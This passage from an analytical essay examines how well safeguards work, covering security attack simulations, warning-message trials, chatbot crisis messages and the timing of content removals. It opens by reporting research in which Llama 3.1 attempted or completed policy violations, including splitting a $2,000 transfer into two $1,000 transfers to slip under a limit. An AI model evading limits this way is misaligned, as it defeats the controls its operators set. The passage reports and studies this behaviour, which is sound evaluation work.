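The exact ratio deserves little weight. It is hard to see why half the attempts failed when the software was letting violations through. The researchers say the model received the same information with blocking on or off, and they removed the randomness from its answers, so its first move should have been the same. Yet in the paper's example, when told to move $2,000, the model tried a single transfer with blocking on and two transfers of $1,000 with blocking off. The figures also come from one group of tasks,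 and the share of scenarios in which Llama attempted or completed a violation ranged from 12% to 85% across all the groups. Llama 3.1 is from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

A simple filter that compared each payment with the limit would have logged the pair of $1,000 transfers as two ordinary transactions.

### Testing defences with simulated attacks

Security teams can learn what their tools miss by attacking their own networks. In *breach and attack simulation*, a company runs harmless copies of known attacks against its live defences. It might try to download disarmed malware or send fake customer records to an outside server. Because the company launched every attack itself, it knows the total number, which ordinary logs lack, and can calculate the share its tools stopped. An AI company could plant test attacks in its own service in the same way.

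Picus Security, which sells these simulations, publishes its customers' pooled results every year. Its *Blue Report 2024* (2024) uses three scores. Prevention effectiveness is the percentage of simulated attacks that the customer's defences blocked. The log score is the percentage that left a record, and the alert score is the percentage that triggered an alert to the security team. The 2025 figures come from the company's press release (Picus Security, 2025). The 2026 figures come from *Picus report finds gaps in post-compromise defence* (Mitchell, 2026) and *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* (Underhill, 2026).

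| Year | Simulated attacks | Blocked | Logged | Alerted | Data theft blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | not given | 59% | 37% | 16% | not given |
| 2024 | 136 million | 69% | 54% | 12% | 9% |
| 2025 | 160 million | 62% | 54% | 14% | 3% |
| 2026 | 338 million | 69% | 58% | 14% | 7% |

The first score, which Picus calls prevention, measures blocked simulated attacks. These attacks would not have harmed anyone even if they had got through, and the simulation does not retry a blocked attack by another route, as a real attacker would.

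The largest gap is between logging and alerting. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of attacks that customers logged rose by 21 percentage points, while the share that raised an alert fell by two points. A company could truthfully say it was recording far more malicious activity, while its security team was alerted to slightly less of it. The gap was wider in some industries. In 2025, professional services firms logged 76% of simulated attacks and raised alerts for 5%, according to Help Net Security's *Weak alerting and slipping prevention raise risk levels for CISOs* (2025). Government bodies and non-profits logged 73% and raised alerts for 50%.

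Alerts depend on rules that search the logs for suspicious patterns, and these rules can fail unnoticed. Help Net Security describes rules that never triggered because of outdated logic or a faulty connection between systems. In 2025, half of the problems Picus found with the rules involved collecting logs. By 2026 that share had fallen to 41%, while the share involving performance had roughly doubled to 49%. Customers seem to have become better at collecting logs than at searching them.

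In 2026, defences failed to block 31 of every 100 simulated attacks, and 14 of every 100 raised an alert. Even if every alert was for an attack that got through, another 17 got through without one. This assumes that the alert score covers all simulated attacks, as Picus's definition suggests. One passage in the 2024 report implies that the score covers only attacks that got past the defences, in which case about 27 got through without an alert. Either way, a team that relied on alerts would have missed at least half of the attacks that its tools let through.

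### Quiet attacks after a login

The 69% is an average, and results varied widely between kinds of attack. Once a simulated attacker had logged in, customers' defences blocked only 37% of its actions. When the attacker tried to spread to other computers by running a system service, a noisy technique, the defences stopped about 90% of attempts. They stopped only about 10% of attempts to look around the network and gather information.

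Many of these quiet actions resemble ordinary work. Administrators also list shared folders and check who is logged in, so a tool that blocked every such action would make the network unusable. The hardest case is an attacker with a real employee's password. In the 2025 tests, attacks using valid credentials succeeded 98% of the time.

The block rate for single actions can differ greatly from the block rate for whole attacks. Suppose an intruder needs five steps to reach a company's customer records, and the defences have an independent 37% chance of blocking each one. If a single block ends the attack, the intruder succeeds only about 10% of the time (0.63^5 ≈ 0.1), so the defences are much better than the 37% figure suggests. But an intruder who uses only quiet techniques, each with a 10% chance of being blocked, succeeds about 59% of the time, and one who can try something else after a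 block succeeds even more often. The average block rate across all techniques is therefore a poor guide to how a skilled attacker would fare.

### A second set of tests

SafeBreach, another seller of simulated attacks, sorts each simulated action into one of three groups. An action is "prevented" if a tool blocks it, "detected" if it runs but a tool logs it or raises an alert, and "missed" if it runs without a log or alert. SafeBreach's *2026 State of the Breach Report* (2026) describes detection as "visibility, but not protection". These results are easier to interpret than Picus's scores because each action belongs to only one group.

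SafeBreach's average block rates in customers' 2025 tests ranged from 64.3% in information technology to 85.2% in media and entertainment. These rates look broadly similar to Picus's, but the two firms' results differ widely for particular kinds of protection. SafeBreach reports that tools for preventing data leaks blocked about 70% of simulated actions, while Picus found that its customers blocked 3% of data theft in 2025 and 7% in 2026. Tools that protect individual computers blocked about 53% at SafeBreach, compared with 83% in Picus's 2026 results. Tougher tests or weaker customers at one firm can't alone explain these differences, because each firm reports the higher figure in one of the two categories. More likely, the firms ran different attacks and grouped them differently, so neither firm's figures can serve as a general estimate of how well such tools work.

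SafeBreach does not always clearly separate the outcomes of its simulations. It published blocked and missed percentages for simulations of seven attacks that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, had warned about in 2025. For five of the seven, the two percentages add up to 100%, leaving no share for attacks that a tool detected but did not block. Either there were almost none, or SafeBreach counted them as missed. For a campaign by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, SafeBreach gives the blocked share as 63% in one place and 53% in another, although the missed share is about 28% in both.

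The company also switches from rates to counts when it compares the effect of different tools, though its report criticises metrics such as the number of alerts. It says network inspection tools had about 3.5 times the effect of data leak tools because they blocked 58.8 million simulated actions, against 16.4 million. But the data leak tools blocked a larger share of the actions they faced, 70% against 65%. The network tools blocked more in total because customers ran far more simulated actions against them.

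A high overall score can also hide an important weakness. Public sector organisations came second in SafeBreach's ranking by average block rate, and healthcare tied for third, but both were among the worst at stopping an intruder already inside from moving to other computers. SafeBreach attributes healthcare's weakness against quiet attacks partly to a preference for keeping care running over aggressive blocking. That may be a reasonable choice for a hospital, since wrongly blocking a system can also hurt patients.

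### How far to trust the tests

Both firms sell the product that their reports recommend. Low scores are good advertising for more testing, and SafeBreach's report ends with an invitation to talk to one of its experts. The numbers could still be accurate, but the firms choose which results to emphasise, and outsiders cannot check the underlying data. The firms' customers are also not a random sample of companies. Companies that pay for simulated attacks probably take security more seriously than most, which would raise the scores, but they may also aim their tests at suspected weak spots, which would lower them.

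An average block rate can depend heavily on which attacks are tested most. SafeBreach's customers ran about 872,000 simulations of the seven attacks in CISA's warnings. Two-thirds of these simulated one ransomware program, Medusa, which defences blocked 85% of the time. The average block rate is about 78% if the seven attacks are weighted by number of simulations, but 66% if they are weighted equally. If the customers had tested Medusa less often, their average would have fallen without any change in their defences.

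Some of Picus's yearly changes may similarly be due to different customers or different tests. In 2026 the score for education fell by 30 points to 40%, transport rose by 29 points to 79%, and South Asia went from last among the world's regions to tied for first. Defences can change quickly when a company buys a new tool or misconfigures an old one, but that may not fully explain such large changes across whole industries and regions. The fall in the overall score from 69% to 62% and its return to 69% could also be partly due to different customers or tests.

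The tests also leave out false alarms. Both firms report how often tools blocked simulated attacks, but these rates don't show how often the same tools blocked legitimate work. The rates measure recall but not precision, so a tool that blocked everything would score 100%.

Even so, a simulation on a live network is better evidence than a log, and often better than a laboratory test. Picus found that products that scored 100% in evaluations by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, performed very unevenly once customers installed them. Picus attributes this to differences in configuration, how the products worked with other tools, and the attacks they faced. The HSE's antivirus software, for example, could have done well in a laboratory test with blocking switched on.

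CISA, which has no security products to sell, tests organisations' networks by breaking into them, and its results are a useful check on the vendors' findings. In 2026 it described its attacks on two operators of critical infrastructure. *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that CISA's teams gained control of the *domain*, the system that manages an organisation's accounts and computers, at both. Only one operator detected and contained the initial intrusion. Two cases are too few to give a rate, but they support the vendors' finding that intruders can get a long way inside a network without anyone noticing. At the operator that detected nothing, a report of threats found during the test would have shown zero.

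## Experiments on whether warnings change what people do

A warning works only if a real person responds to it, so simulated attacks can't test it as they can test a block. Researchers instead show the warning to some people, withhold it from others and compare what the two groups do. In such trials, the most effective warning led about a quarter of the people who saw it to turn back, while some security training made almost no difference.

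### The net effect of one warning

Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues set up a men's fitness website in Australia with advertisements for a fake pornography site, as reported in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (2022). The advertisements offered free access to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. Over seven months, 528 visitors clicked on an advertisement, and software randomly assigned them to three groups. A comparison group of 102 went straight to the fake site's front page. Another 177 first saw a full-screen warning that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime. The remaining 249 saw the same warning with an animation of a man being arrested. The researchers recorded who then clicked "enter" on the front page.

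Of the 177 people who saw the plain warning, 76 still clicked "enter". A dashboard might report 177 warnings, or 101 people deterred. But 41 of the 102 people who saw no warning didn't click "enter" either, perhaps because they lost interest. The effect of the warning is what remains after subtracting the people who would have turned back anyway:

*Acts changed by the warning* = warnings shown × (share who go ahead without it − share who go ahead with it)

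= 177 × (59.8% − 42.9%) ≈ 30

The warning turned back about one person for every six times it was shown, and it accounted for fewer than a third of the people who didn't enter. The groups were small, so the true effect could plausibly be from about 5 to 29 people turned back per 100 warnings. The animated version turned back 22 per 100, but the difference between the versions was not statistically significant.

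An earlier trial by the same team, *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users* (2022), used "barely legal" pornography as the bait. Without a warning, 27% of people turned back, compared with 38% to 52% of those who saw one, depending on the message. Every 100 warnings therefore turned back 11 to 25 people who would otherwise have continued. The most effective message mentioned possible arrest.

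CrimeSolutions, a US government site that reviews crime programmes, rates these warnings "Effective" at reducing access to child abuse material, but the trials support a narrower claim. For legal and ethical reasons, the researchers could not offer real abuse material, and a man who is curious about an advertisement is probably easier to deter than one who is looking for such material. The warned groups also had an extra page to get past, so some people may have left because of the interruption rather than the message. The researchers measured one click and did not follow anyone afterwards, so they could not tell whether men who turned back soon visited another pornography site.

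### Warnings on real searches for child abuse material

From early 2021, Pornhub showed a warning to British users whose searches contained terms it associated with child abuse material. In March 2022 it added a simple chatbot that directed them to a helpline. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, counted 4.4 million warnings by the end of August 2023. WIRED presented these warnings as millions of people stopped in its headline, *A Pornhub Chatbot Stopped Millions From Searching for Child Abuse Videos*. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, the charity that runs the helpline, says on its *Chatbot* page that one warning was "enough to deter users in 82% of sessions".

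The 82% is the share of warned sessions in which the user triggered only one warning. Some of those users would have made only one such search anyway, and there was no unwarned group from which to estimate how many. Some of the search terms were ambiguous. A session depends on a browser cookie, so somebody who browses privately and searches again the next day may look like two people who each stopped after one warning.

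The trend in searches is better evidence. In July 2021, when Pornhub showed only the warning, 0.101% of searches triggered it. The share was 0.080% in July 2022, with the chatbot running, and 0.088% in July 2023, when Pornhub had temporarily switched the chatbot off. The rise after the switch-off suggests the chatbot deterred some searches. But Pornhub had also changed the warning's wording that spring, and the share would also fall if users learned which words to avoid. The effect of the warning itself is unknown because the researchers had no data from before it appeared. They also could not tell whether users had moved to other sites or the dark web.

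The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and led to 1,656 requests for information, 490 visits to the charity's website and at least 68 calls or chats with its helpline. That is about one visit per 5,700 appearances. Even so, getting a few dozen people to seek help could matter a great deal if some of them would otherwise have abused children.

The wording of a warning can affect how many people seek help. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (2026) studied a search engine on Tor, a network that hides its users' identities, where just over three million searches triggered warnings. In one part of the study, the researchers varied the message at random from day to day, and every alternative drew more clicks on help resources than a neutral message did. Because the order was random, weekdays or news events are unlikely to explain the result. However, everyone in this comparison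 saw a warning, and a person can click on a help page and still keep searching.

### Twitter's prompt before an offensive reply

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports a much larger trial at Twitter, where all three authors then worked. It covered 219,052 users who tried to post an English reply that a classifier scored as offensive. Twitter showed half of them a prompt to review the reply, with options to edit it, delete it or post it anyway, and showed the other half no prompt.

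Users cancelled 9% of the prompted replies and revised 22%, so Twitter could have reported that 31% of its prompts worked. But when the researchers read 100 of the revised replies, only 37 had become less offensive. Users had changed nothing of substance in 23, disguised a swear word in 18 (for example, with asterisks), and made three worse. About 17% of prompts therefore led to a cancelled or milder reply.

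Over the six-week trial, users in the prompted group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies, 6.4% fewer than the 6.20 in the comparison group. This 6.4% can't be compared directly with the 31%, because it is a share of all the offensive replies these users sent, and Twitter prompted them on only some of those, at most two a day. Across 109,501 users, the difference of 0.40 replies per user comes to about 44,000 fewer offensive replies. Twitter showed about 213,000 prompts, so there were about 21 fewer offensive replies for every 100 prompts, with a plausible range of 13 to 28.

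That is slightly more than the 17 per 100 that users cancelled or softened when prompted, perhaps because the prompts also changed what people wrote later. The prompted group had 12.9% fewer users who composed five or more offensive replies. (This figure is calculated from the paper's counts; its discussion gives 20%.) Prompted users did not post fewer replies overall, and the replies they received were also slightly less offensive.

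As in the Facebook study of deleted comments, the platform's own classifier measured the result, so an insult disguised with asterisks could have counted as an improvement. Before the trial, human annotators had agreed with the classifier on 95% of a sample, but that sample contained only replies the classifier had flagged.

### Browser warnings

The most successful warnings in these studies are the ones browsers show before loading a dangerous website. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) collected data on 25.4 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Firefox users clicked through 7% of warnings about malware and 9% of those about phishing, in which a fake site tricks people into giving up passwords. Chrome users clicked through 23% and 18%, respectively.

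The study had no comparison group, but this matters less than usual because the user had already asked for the page, and without the warning the browser would normally have loaded it. Nearly all the sites on the browsers' list were dangerous. More than three-quarters of these warnings therefore seem to have stopped a visit to a dangerous site, at least temporarily. Akhawe and Felt did not measure whether people came back later. The number of harms averted would be smaller, since a phishing site harms only people who fall for it.

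Browsers also show a warning when they can't verify a site's identity. Users clicked through these warnings much more often, 33% of the time in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. Many of the warnings were false alarms caused by badly configured websites, so leaving the page often prevented no harm.

Part of the gap between the browsers' click-through rates may be due to how often each browser repeated its warnings. By default, Firefox saved a user's choice to trust a site, while Chrome repeated the warning at every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine a user who leaves one suspect site when warned and visits a second one nine times. For the same behavior, Firefox would record two warnings and a click-through rate of 50%, while Chrome would record ten warnings and a rate of 90%.

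### Phishing training

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks the link. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed a randomised trial of this practice at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. The organisation sent 19,789 employees one fake email in each of eight months in 2023. Employees who clicked saw one of four kinds of training page or, in the comparison group, an ordinary error page.

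On average, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the comparison group's. The choice of email mattered far more. An email about the recipient's Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about a change to the vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8%. An employer that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June could see clicks fall by 94% and credit its training, even if nobody had learned anything.

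The effect was probably small partly because few people did the training. The trial produced 15,332 training sessions, which a company could report as employees trained, but more than half ended within ten seconds and employees completed only 24%. People who completed an interactive session were 19% less likely to click on a later email than people who were given one but didn't complete it. This could partly be because careful people are more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because people who completed a plain page of advice did no better afterwards.

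All employees also had to take a yearly security course. Those who had taken it recently were no less likely to click than those who had taken it long before. This comparison was not randomised, but it does not support counting completed courses as protection.

### Why the effects differ

The user's intent probably explains much of the variation. People about to open a malware site don't want malware, so the browser's warning helps them, but people looking for abuse material want what the warning is about. On Pornhub, a small group of 5,637 sessions kept triggering warnings, and in sessions with eight or more warnings, users searched for abuse material at about the same rate at the end as at the start. By contrast, many people who write an offensive reply are angry and may regret it later. Even habitual offenders on Twitter cancelled 11% of their first prompted replies, the same share as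 people who received only one prompt.

Repetition tends to weaken a warning. Twitter users became less likely to cancel or revise a tweet with each further prompt they saw. Chrome users clicked through 82% of the most common type of identity warning, but only 57% of the rarer warnings about expired certificates. They also clicked through the common type faster. This fits with people no longer paying attention to warnings they see often, though the types of warning also differed in other ways. Phishing training showed no such decline, as employees completed 23% of first sessions and 24% of later ones, perhaps because they had little interest from the start.

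The consequences of ignoring a warning also matter. The honeypot warnings raised the possibility of a crime or an arrest, while a Twitter user could post anyway with one tap and an employee could close the training page without penalty. Ho and colleagues cite another trial in which emails that threatened consequences for future failures worked as well as training. Small inconveniences seem to matter less. Firefox required three clicks to bypass an identity warning, and about 85% of people who reached the last click went through with it. Users can also lose out by heeding a warning if they need the website.

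### Crisis messages in AI chatbots

Chatbots often respond to signs of suicidal thinking with a helpline number. As of late 2026, there seem to be no published trials of whether these messages change what users do. Withholding a helpline number from suicidal people would be hard to justify, but a company could vary the wording at random, as the researchers did on Tor. Individual cases can't show whether the messages have an effect. For example, nobody knows what would have happened to Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, without ChatGPT's messages.

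Recent research mostly measures the chatbot or the detection system. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) counts how many times, up to ten, a user can refuse outside help while the chatbot keeps recommending it. A chatbot therefore gets the top score by still recommending help to someone who has refused it ten times. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* describes a mental health chatbot with human oversight and reports that 172 of 650 users with clinical symptoms set off at least one risk alert within 30 days. That count supports the study's conclusion that such a system is workable, but it doesn't show that the system kept those users safe.

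*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) asked people what they did after turning to AI in a mental health crisis. One respondent, frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", went to sleep without calling one. In total, 16% of respondents said they went to sleep. The researchers regard this as a sign that the immediate danger had eased, although they would have preferred a more positive step. The repeated advice did not get that one respondent to call, but without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the conversation helped them get through the night.

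## How far removed posts had already spread

Social networks often remove a post only after many people have read it, so a removal can be justified and still prevent little. Suppose 10,000 people would have seen a post and 9,000 of them already have. Removing it reduces its total audience by only a tenth, but still adds one to the platform's removal count. Removal counts don't show how far each post had spread, so researchers outside the platforms have had to estimate it.

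### Reconstructing removals on Facebook

In *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023) studied the Facebook pages of 2,551 American news sources around the time of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The pages ranged from reliable publishers to known spreaders of misinformation. The researchers planned the study after the attack, but another project had already been collecting these pages' posts through CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool that listed public posts and the reactions to them. Posts that disappeared from Facebook also disappeared from CrowdTangle.

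The earlier project had run two crawls a day, one to find new posts and the other to update the like, comment and share counts on at least two weeks of older posts. Goldstein and colleagues crawled the same pages again in September 2021. If a post was gone, they used the time of the last daily crawl that found it as the time it disappeared. A post published at noon on Monday and last seen at nine on Tuesday morning would be recorded as lasting 21 hours, although it might have stayed up until just before Wednesday's crawl.

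The pages published about two million posts between 14 December 2020 and 15 January 2021, and 10,811 of them disappeared. Of these, 3,497 disappeared along with their entire page, and the researchers analysed those separately.

The next step was to predict how each removed post would have done if it had stayed up. The researchers measured *engagement*, the total of likes and other reactions, comments and shares, because CrowdTangle did not show views. For each page, they calculated how much engagement its surviving posts had gained on average by each age. *Prevented engagement* is what such a post would still have gained after the removed post was last seen:

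*Share prevented* = predicted engagement after removal ÷ (engagement before removal + predicted engagement after removal)

If a post had 800 engagements when it disappeared, and the page's posts typically gain another 200 after reaching the age it had then, the removal prevented 200 of an expected 1,000 engagements, or 20%. Viral posts gain engagement differently, so the researchers used separate growth curves for them.

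To check the method, the researchers treated about 10,000 surviving posts as if they had been removed. The predictions were about 90% accurate for ordinary posts and 84% for viral ones. Many of the errors cancelled out, so the predicted totals were within 3.2% and 4.5% of the true ones, respectively. This suggests the method works for posts that survived, but posts that break the rules may behave differently. If they hold people's attention for longer than a page's other posts, removing them prevented more than the study estimates.

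### Removal after 21 hours

In the three weeks before 4 January, 3,843 individual posts disappeared, half of them within 21 hours of publication. 90% of all engagement with posts came within the first 30 hours. The removed posts had already collected 3.8 million engagements, and their removal prevented about a million more, or 21.2% of the predicted total.

Only 61 of the removed posts were viral, but they had received 45% of the engagement. They also stayed up slightly longer, for a median of 24 hours. A count of removals gives viral and ordinary posts equal weight, although removing a viral post prevented 7,289 engagements on average, about 48 times the 151 prevented by removing an ordinary one.

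The number of removals and the engagement they prevented also changed differently after the riot. The daily figures for prevented engagement below are calculated from the study's totals and exclude pages that vanished entirely.

| Period | Removals a day | Share of predicted engagement prevented | Engagements prevented a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 December–3 January | 183 | 21.2% | about 47,000 |
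| 4–11 January | 146 | 25.8% | about 103,000 |
| 12–15 January | 575 | 14.9% | about 142,000 |

(For 4–11 January, the paper's totals imply a share of about 20%, not the 25.8% it reports.)

In the week around the riot, Facebook pages lost slightly fewer posts a day than before, but the removals prevented about twice as much engagement because more of the posts were viral. On 11 January, Facebook announced that it would remove content containing "Stop the Steal", the slogan of those who claimed that Donald Trump had won the election. Removals then roughly quadrupled. Nearly half of the posts removed from 12 January, 1,075 out of 2,300, had been up for more than 30 hours, and removing them prevented only 0.60% of their predicted engagement. That comes to about 15,000 engagements, less than 3% of what all the removals in those four days prevented. (The paper's introduction gives the number of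 these late removals as 1,416, but its table shows that this is the total for the whole study.)

*Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025), a later study with more frequent checks, similarly estimated that removals prevented 24–30% of the predicted engagement with posts in English, Ukrainian and Russian. The study followed 2.6 million posts from 17,504 news and entertainment pages in the summer of 2023, checking every six hours for English and every two hours for the other languages, according to Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* (2025). Posts took a median of three hours to get half of their engagement, so Facebook would have to remove a typical post within about three hours to prevent half of its engagement.

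### What the crawls missed

Goldstein and colleagues could not tell whether Facebook had removed a post or its author had deleted it. One page in their data belonged to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which confirmed that it takes down posts about missing children once the children are found. Its 185 deleted posts stayed up for a median of 2.4 days, compared with 0.9 days for all the posts that disappeared. Across the other pages, removals slowed sharply about 30 hours after publication, which suggests a common process was responsible rather than hundreds of publishers acting separately. Facebook therefore probably removed most of the posts, though this evidence is indirect.

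The researchers also couldn't see posts that Facebook blocked before publication, and could easily miss those it removed within a few hours. Counting these posts could change the estimate considerably. The researchers mention Facebook's claim that it deletes up to 90% of violations before people are likely to have seen them. Suppose a platform blocks nine of every ten forbidden posts at once and prevents 21% of the engagement with the tenth. If all ten would have been equally popular, it prevents about 92% of the total engagement. But if Facebook's 90%, like its proactive rate, covers only the violations it found, the share of engagement prevented would be lower. News pages may also differ from the rest of Facebook, since a newsworthy post can require a more careful review.

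The daily crawls probably made the removals that the researchers did see look more effective than they were. A post could gain engagement for up to 24 hours after the last crawl that found it, and the study counted that engagement as prevented.

Engagement is also only a rough guide to harm, since preventing a thousand likes on a misleading advertisement may matter much less than preventing ten shares of a call to violence. The data did not include images or videos, so the researchers could not properly examine what the removed posts contained. Most of the removed posts in the 2023 study were some form of spam, according to Northeastern University.

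### Takedown delays on five platforms

In *Delayed takedown of illegal content on social media makes moderation ineffective*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured how long content such as pirated videos and terrorist propaganda stayed up on five platforms before the platforms removed it as illegal. They used 2024 records from the public database where platforms file their moderation decisions under EU rules.

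They summarised the delays with a *survival curve*, which gives the share of items still online after a given time:

P(t) = e^(−t/τ)

Here t is the number of days since posting, τ (the Greek letter tau) is the average delay before removal, and e is about 2.718. The formula is correct only if an item has the same chance of removal every day, however long it has been up. TikTok's average delay was six days, so about 85% of items (e^(−1/6)) are still up after one day and about 37% (e^(−1)) after six days.

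The delays below are from the paper's February 2026 version, and the last column follows from the formula.

| Platform | Records of illegal content | Average delay | Still up after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 93,358 | 6 days | 1% |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days | 38% |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days | 71% |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days | 80% |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days | 90% |

Facebook's 31 days is far longer than the 21 hours that Goldstein and colleagues found, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Facebook filed nearly 488 million decisions in 2024 and classed only about one in 57,000 as concerning illegal content. Platforms usually find it easier to cite their own rules than the law, so the few cases they class as illegal may be unusually difficult. The earlier study's daily crawls also ended on 18 January 2021, so it could not have timed a removal that came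 months later.

The averages also mix different kinds of content. About 92% of YouTube's records concern copyright, where the average delay was 276 days, compared with 12 days for hate speech. For content that endangers children, the average was 88 days on YouTube and one day on TikTok.

A platform's average delay can rise even as its moderation improves, for example when it starts searching its archive and removes thousands of old videos. The database covers only items that a platform eventually removed, so the average delay doesn't account for illegal posts that nobody ever found.

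The formula fits short delays reasonably well but underestimates how many items stay up for a very long time, so Truong and colleagues call their averages optimistic. In an earlier version of the paper, they fitted the curve giving more weight to the longest delays. This raised the estimated time TikTok took to remove half of its illegal items from 4 days to 1,221. Such a large difference suggests that no single number describes TikTok's delays well.

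Much of the delay seems to come before the platform knows about the content. Most platforms report a median of less than 24 hours between receiving a notice and acting on it. A platform can truthfully say that it deals with reports within a day, even if the posts had been up for weeks before anyone reported them. A legal deadline that starts with the report wouldn't shorten that earlier delay.

### From delay to exposure in a simulated network

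The database does not show how many people saw each item, so Truong and colleagues estimated this with a simulation of roughly 10,000 accounts that follow one another in a pattern taken from Twitter. At each step, an account posts a new message or reposts one from its feed, favouring messages that are appealing, recent and already popular. About 1% of new messages are illegal, and 10% of the accounts produce around 90% of those. When the simulated platform removes a message, it disappears from every feed.

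The researchers ran the simulation 70 times without removals and 70 times with each delay. When the average delay was under nine hours, removal cut both the amount of illegal content in circulation and the number of times accounts saw it by 95–100%. With an average delay of one day, accounts saw illegal content about 60% less often. Beyond 46 days, removal made almost no difference. On this basis, removals of illegal content on Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube came too late to have a noticeable effect, while those on TikTok and Facebook had some effect.

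The conclusion about YouTube is the least convincing. New messages quickly bury old ones in a Twitter-like feed, but people can find a YouTube video through a search years after it was published, so removing a pirated film after 286 days could still prevent many viewings. The simulation also leaves out recommendations from accounts a user does not follow. The results held up when the researchers changed the amount of illegal content, the share of high-risk accounts and the structure of the network, but none of these checks tested whether content on YouTube fades as fast as content on Twitter.

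### Comparing the record with the simulation

The two studies' results for removal within a day seem to conflict. On Facebook, removal after a median of 21 hours was associated with a 21% reduction in engagement, while in the simulation, removal after an average of one day cut exposure by about 60%. Very fast removals probably explain part of the gap. If the average delay is one day and the survival curve holds, the platform removes about 22% of items within six hours, before most people have seen them. The Facebook crawls would have missed many of these removals. The simulation also counts the reposts that a removal stops, whereas the Facebook study counted only engagement with the original post.

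The most reliable Facebook figure is the 3.8 million engagements that the removed posts had already received, because these actually happened. The 21.2% figure also depends on a prediction of what would have happened next. A simulation doesn't need that prediction, but its results apply only to an artificial network whose users follow rules the researchers wrote.

Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues (2026), in *If It Looks Like a User*, used a simulation to test how misleading an estimate from a record can be. They adapted the simulator to match Italian Twitter posts about COVID-19 vaccines and picked out the five accounts that seemed to spread the most low-quality content. For the after-the-fact estimate, they ran the simulation without bans and then deleted those accounts' later posts from the results. They then reran it on the same networks, banned the five accounts partway through and let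 the other accounts react.

The remaining users partly made up for the loss by resharing other low-quality posts, so the bans achieved less than the after-the-fact estimate. The shortfall was 21% with the researchers' best method of choosing the five accounts and 12% with another method, though the second result was borderline statistically significant. Something similar could happen when Facebook removes a post rather than bans an account. If people who would have shared the post share a similar one instead, the 21.2% overstates the drop in engagement with harmful material. How strongly real users compensate is unknown, because the simulator's rules determine how its users react.

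### The case for fast removal

Removal may still work if it happens early enough. Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, fitted a model to 10.5 million Twitter posts about false or misleading stories from the 2020 US election. They estimated that removing every post about a story within 30 minutes would cut the total number of posts about it by 93.8%. Removing them after four hours would cut it by 55.6%. These are best cases, because the platform would have to notice every story, check it and find every post about it in time. The researchers estimated far smaller effects if the platform acted on only a fifth of the stories.

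A platform can also give itself more time by slowing a story down. In the same model, making a story 10% less viral after four hours cut the number of posts by about 45%, nearly as much as removing them all at that point. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that Facebook recommend new posts more slowly, or have people review, before they spread, posts that seem likely to go viral.

Slower removal may still help when one harmful post leads to others. Rizoiu and Schneider (2023), in *Can human moderators ever really rein in harmful online content*, modelled a post's "offspring", the further harmful posts it sets off, and found that removing it after 24 hours could reduce their number by up to 50%. The reduction is smaller for content that spreads and fades quickly. A measure based only on engagement with the original post would miss this benefit.

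Two trials at Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, offer more direct evidence about speed. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports on both, each with 100,000 users. In the 2022 trial, Nextdoor hid an offensive comment from half of the users, but only after someone had reported it and a classifier had given it a high enough score. These users saw only 12% fewer offensive comments than the comparison group, probably because many views came before the report. In the second trial, which began in November 2023, a classifier scored posts and comments almost as soon as users wrote them. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, and views of offensive comments by about 70%.

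Speed may not explain the whole difference between 12% and 95%, because the trials used different classifiers, covered different countries and hid content in different parts of the service. In the second trial, as in Twitter's trial of prompts, the same classifier triggered the safeguard and measured the result, so the 95% excludes offensive posts that the classifier missed. Users in the comparison group saw an average of only 0.085 offensive posts each, so the filter prevented about one view for every twelve people.

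The filter did not lead people to write fewer offensive posts or comments in either trial. This matches the earlier Facebook study, in which deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking but hiding one had no significant effect. Grüning and Katsaros think this may be because Facebook tells people when it deletes their comments, but people don't know when it hides them. If they are right, removing a post too late to limit its audience may still discourage its author from writing another, and prevented engagement does not include that effect.

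## Facebook's public figures compared with its internal estimates

The studies of removal times relied on what outsiders could see of Facebook. A leak in 2021 allowed a more direct comparison between what the company told the public and what its own researchers had estimated.

In 2020 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told Congress that the company removed 94% of the hate speech it found. The next year Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed internal documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Researchers estimated in these documents that Facebook was removing less than 5% of all hate speech on the platform, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A whistleblower's power*, which summarises a Washington Post investigation. One internal estimate was 3–5% for hate speech and 0.6% for violence and incitement.

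### How both figures can be true

The 94% is a share of the hate speech that Facebook found, while the 5% is a share of all hate speech. Similarly, the platform in the earlier example had a proactive rate of 94% but removed only 4% of forbidden posts.

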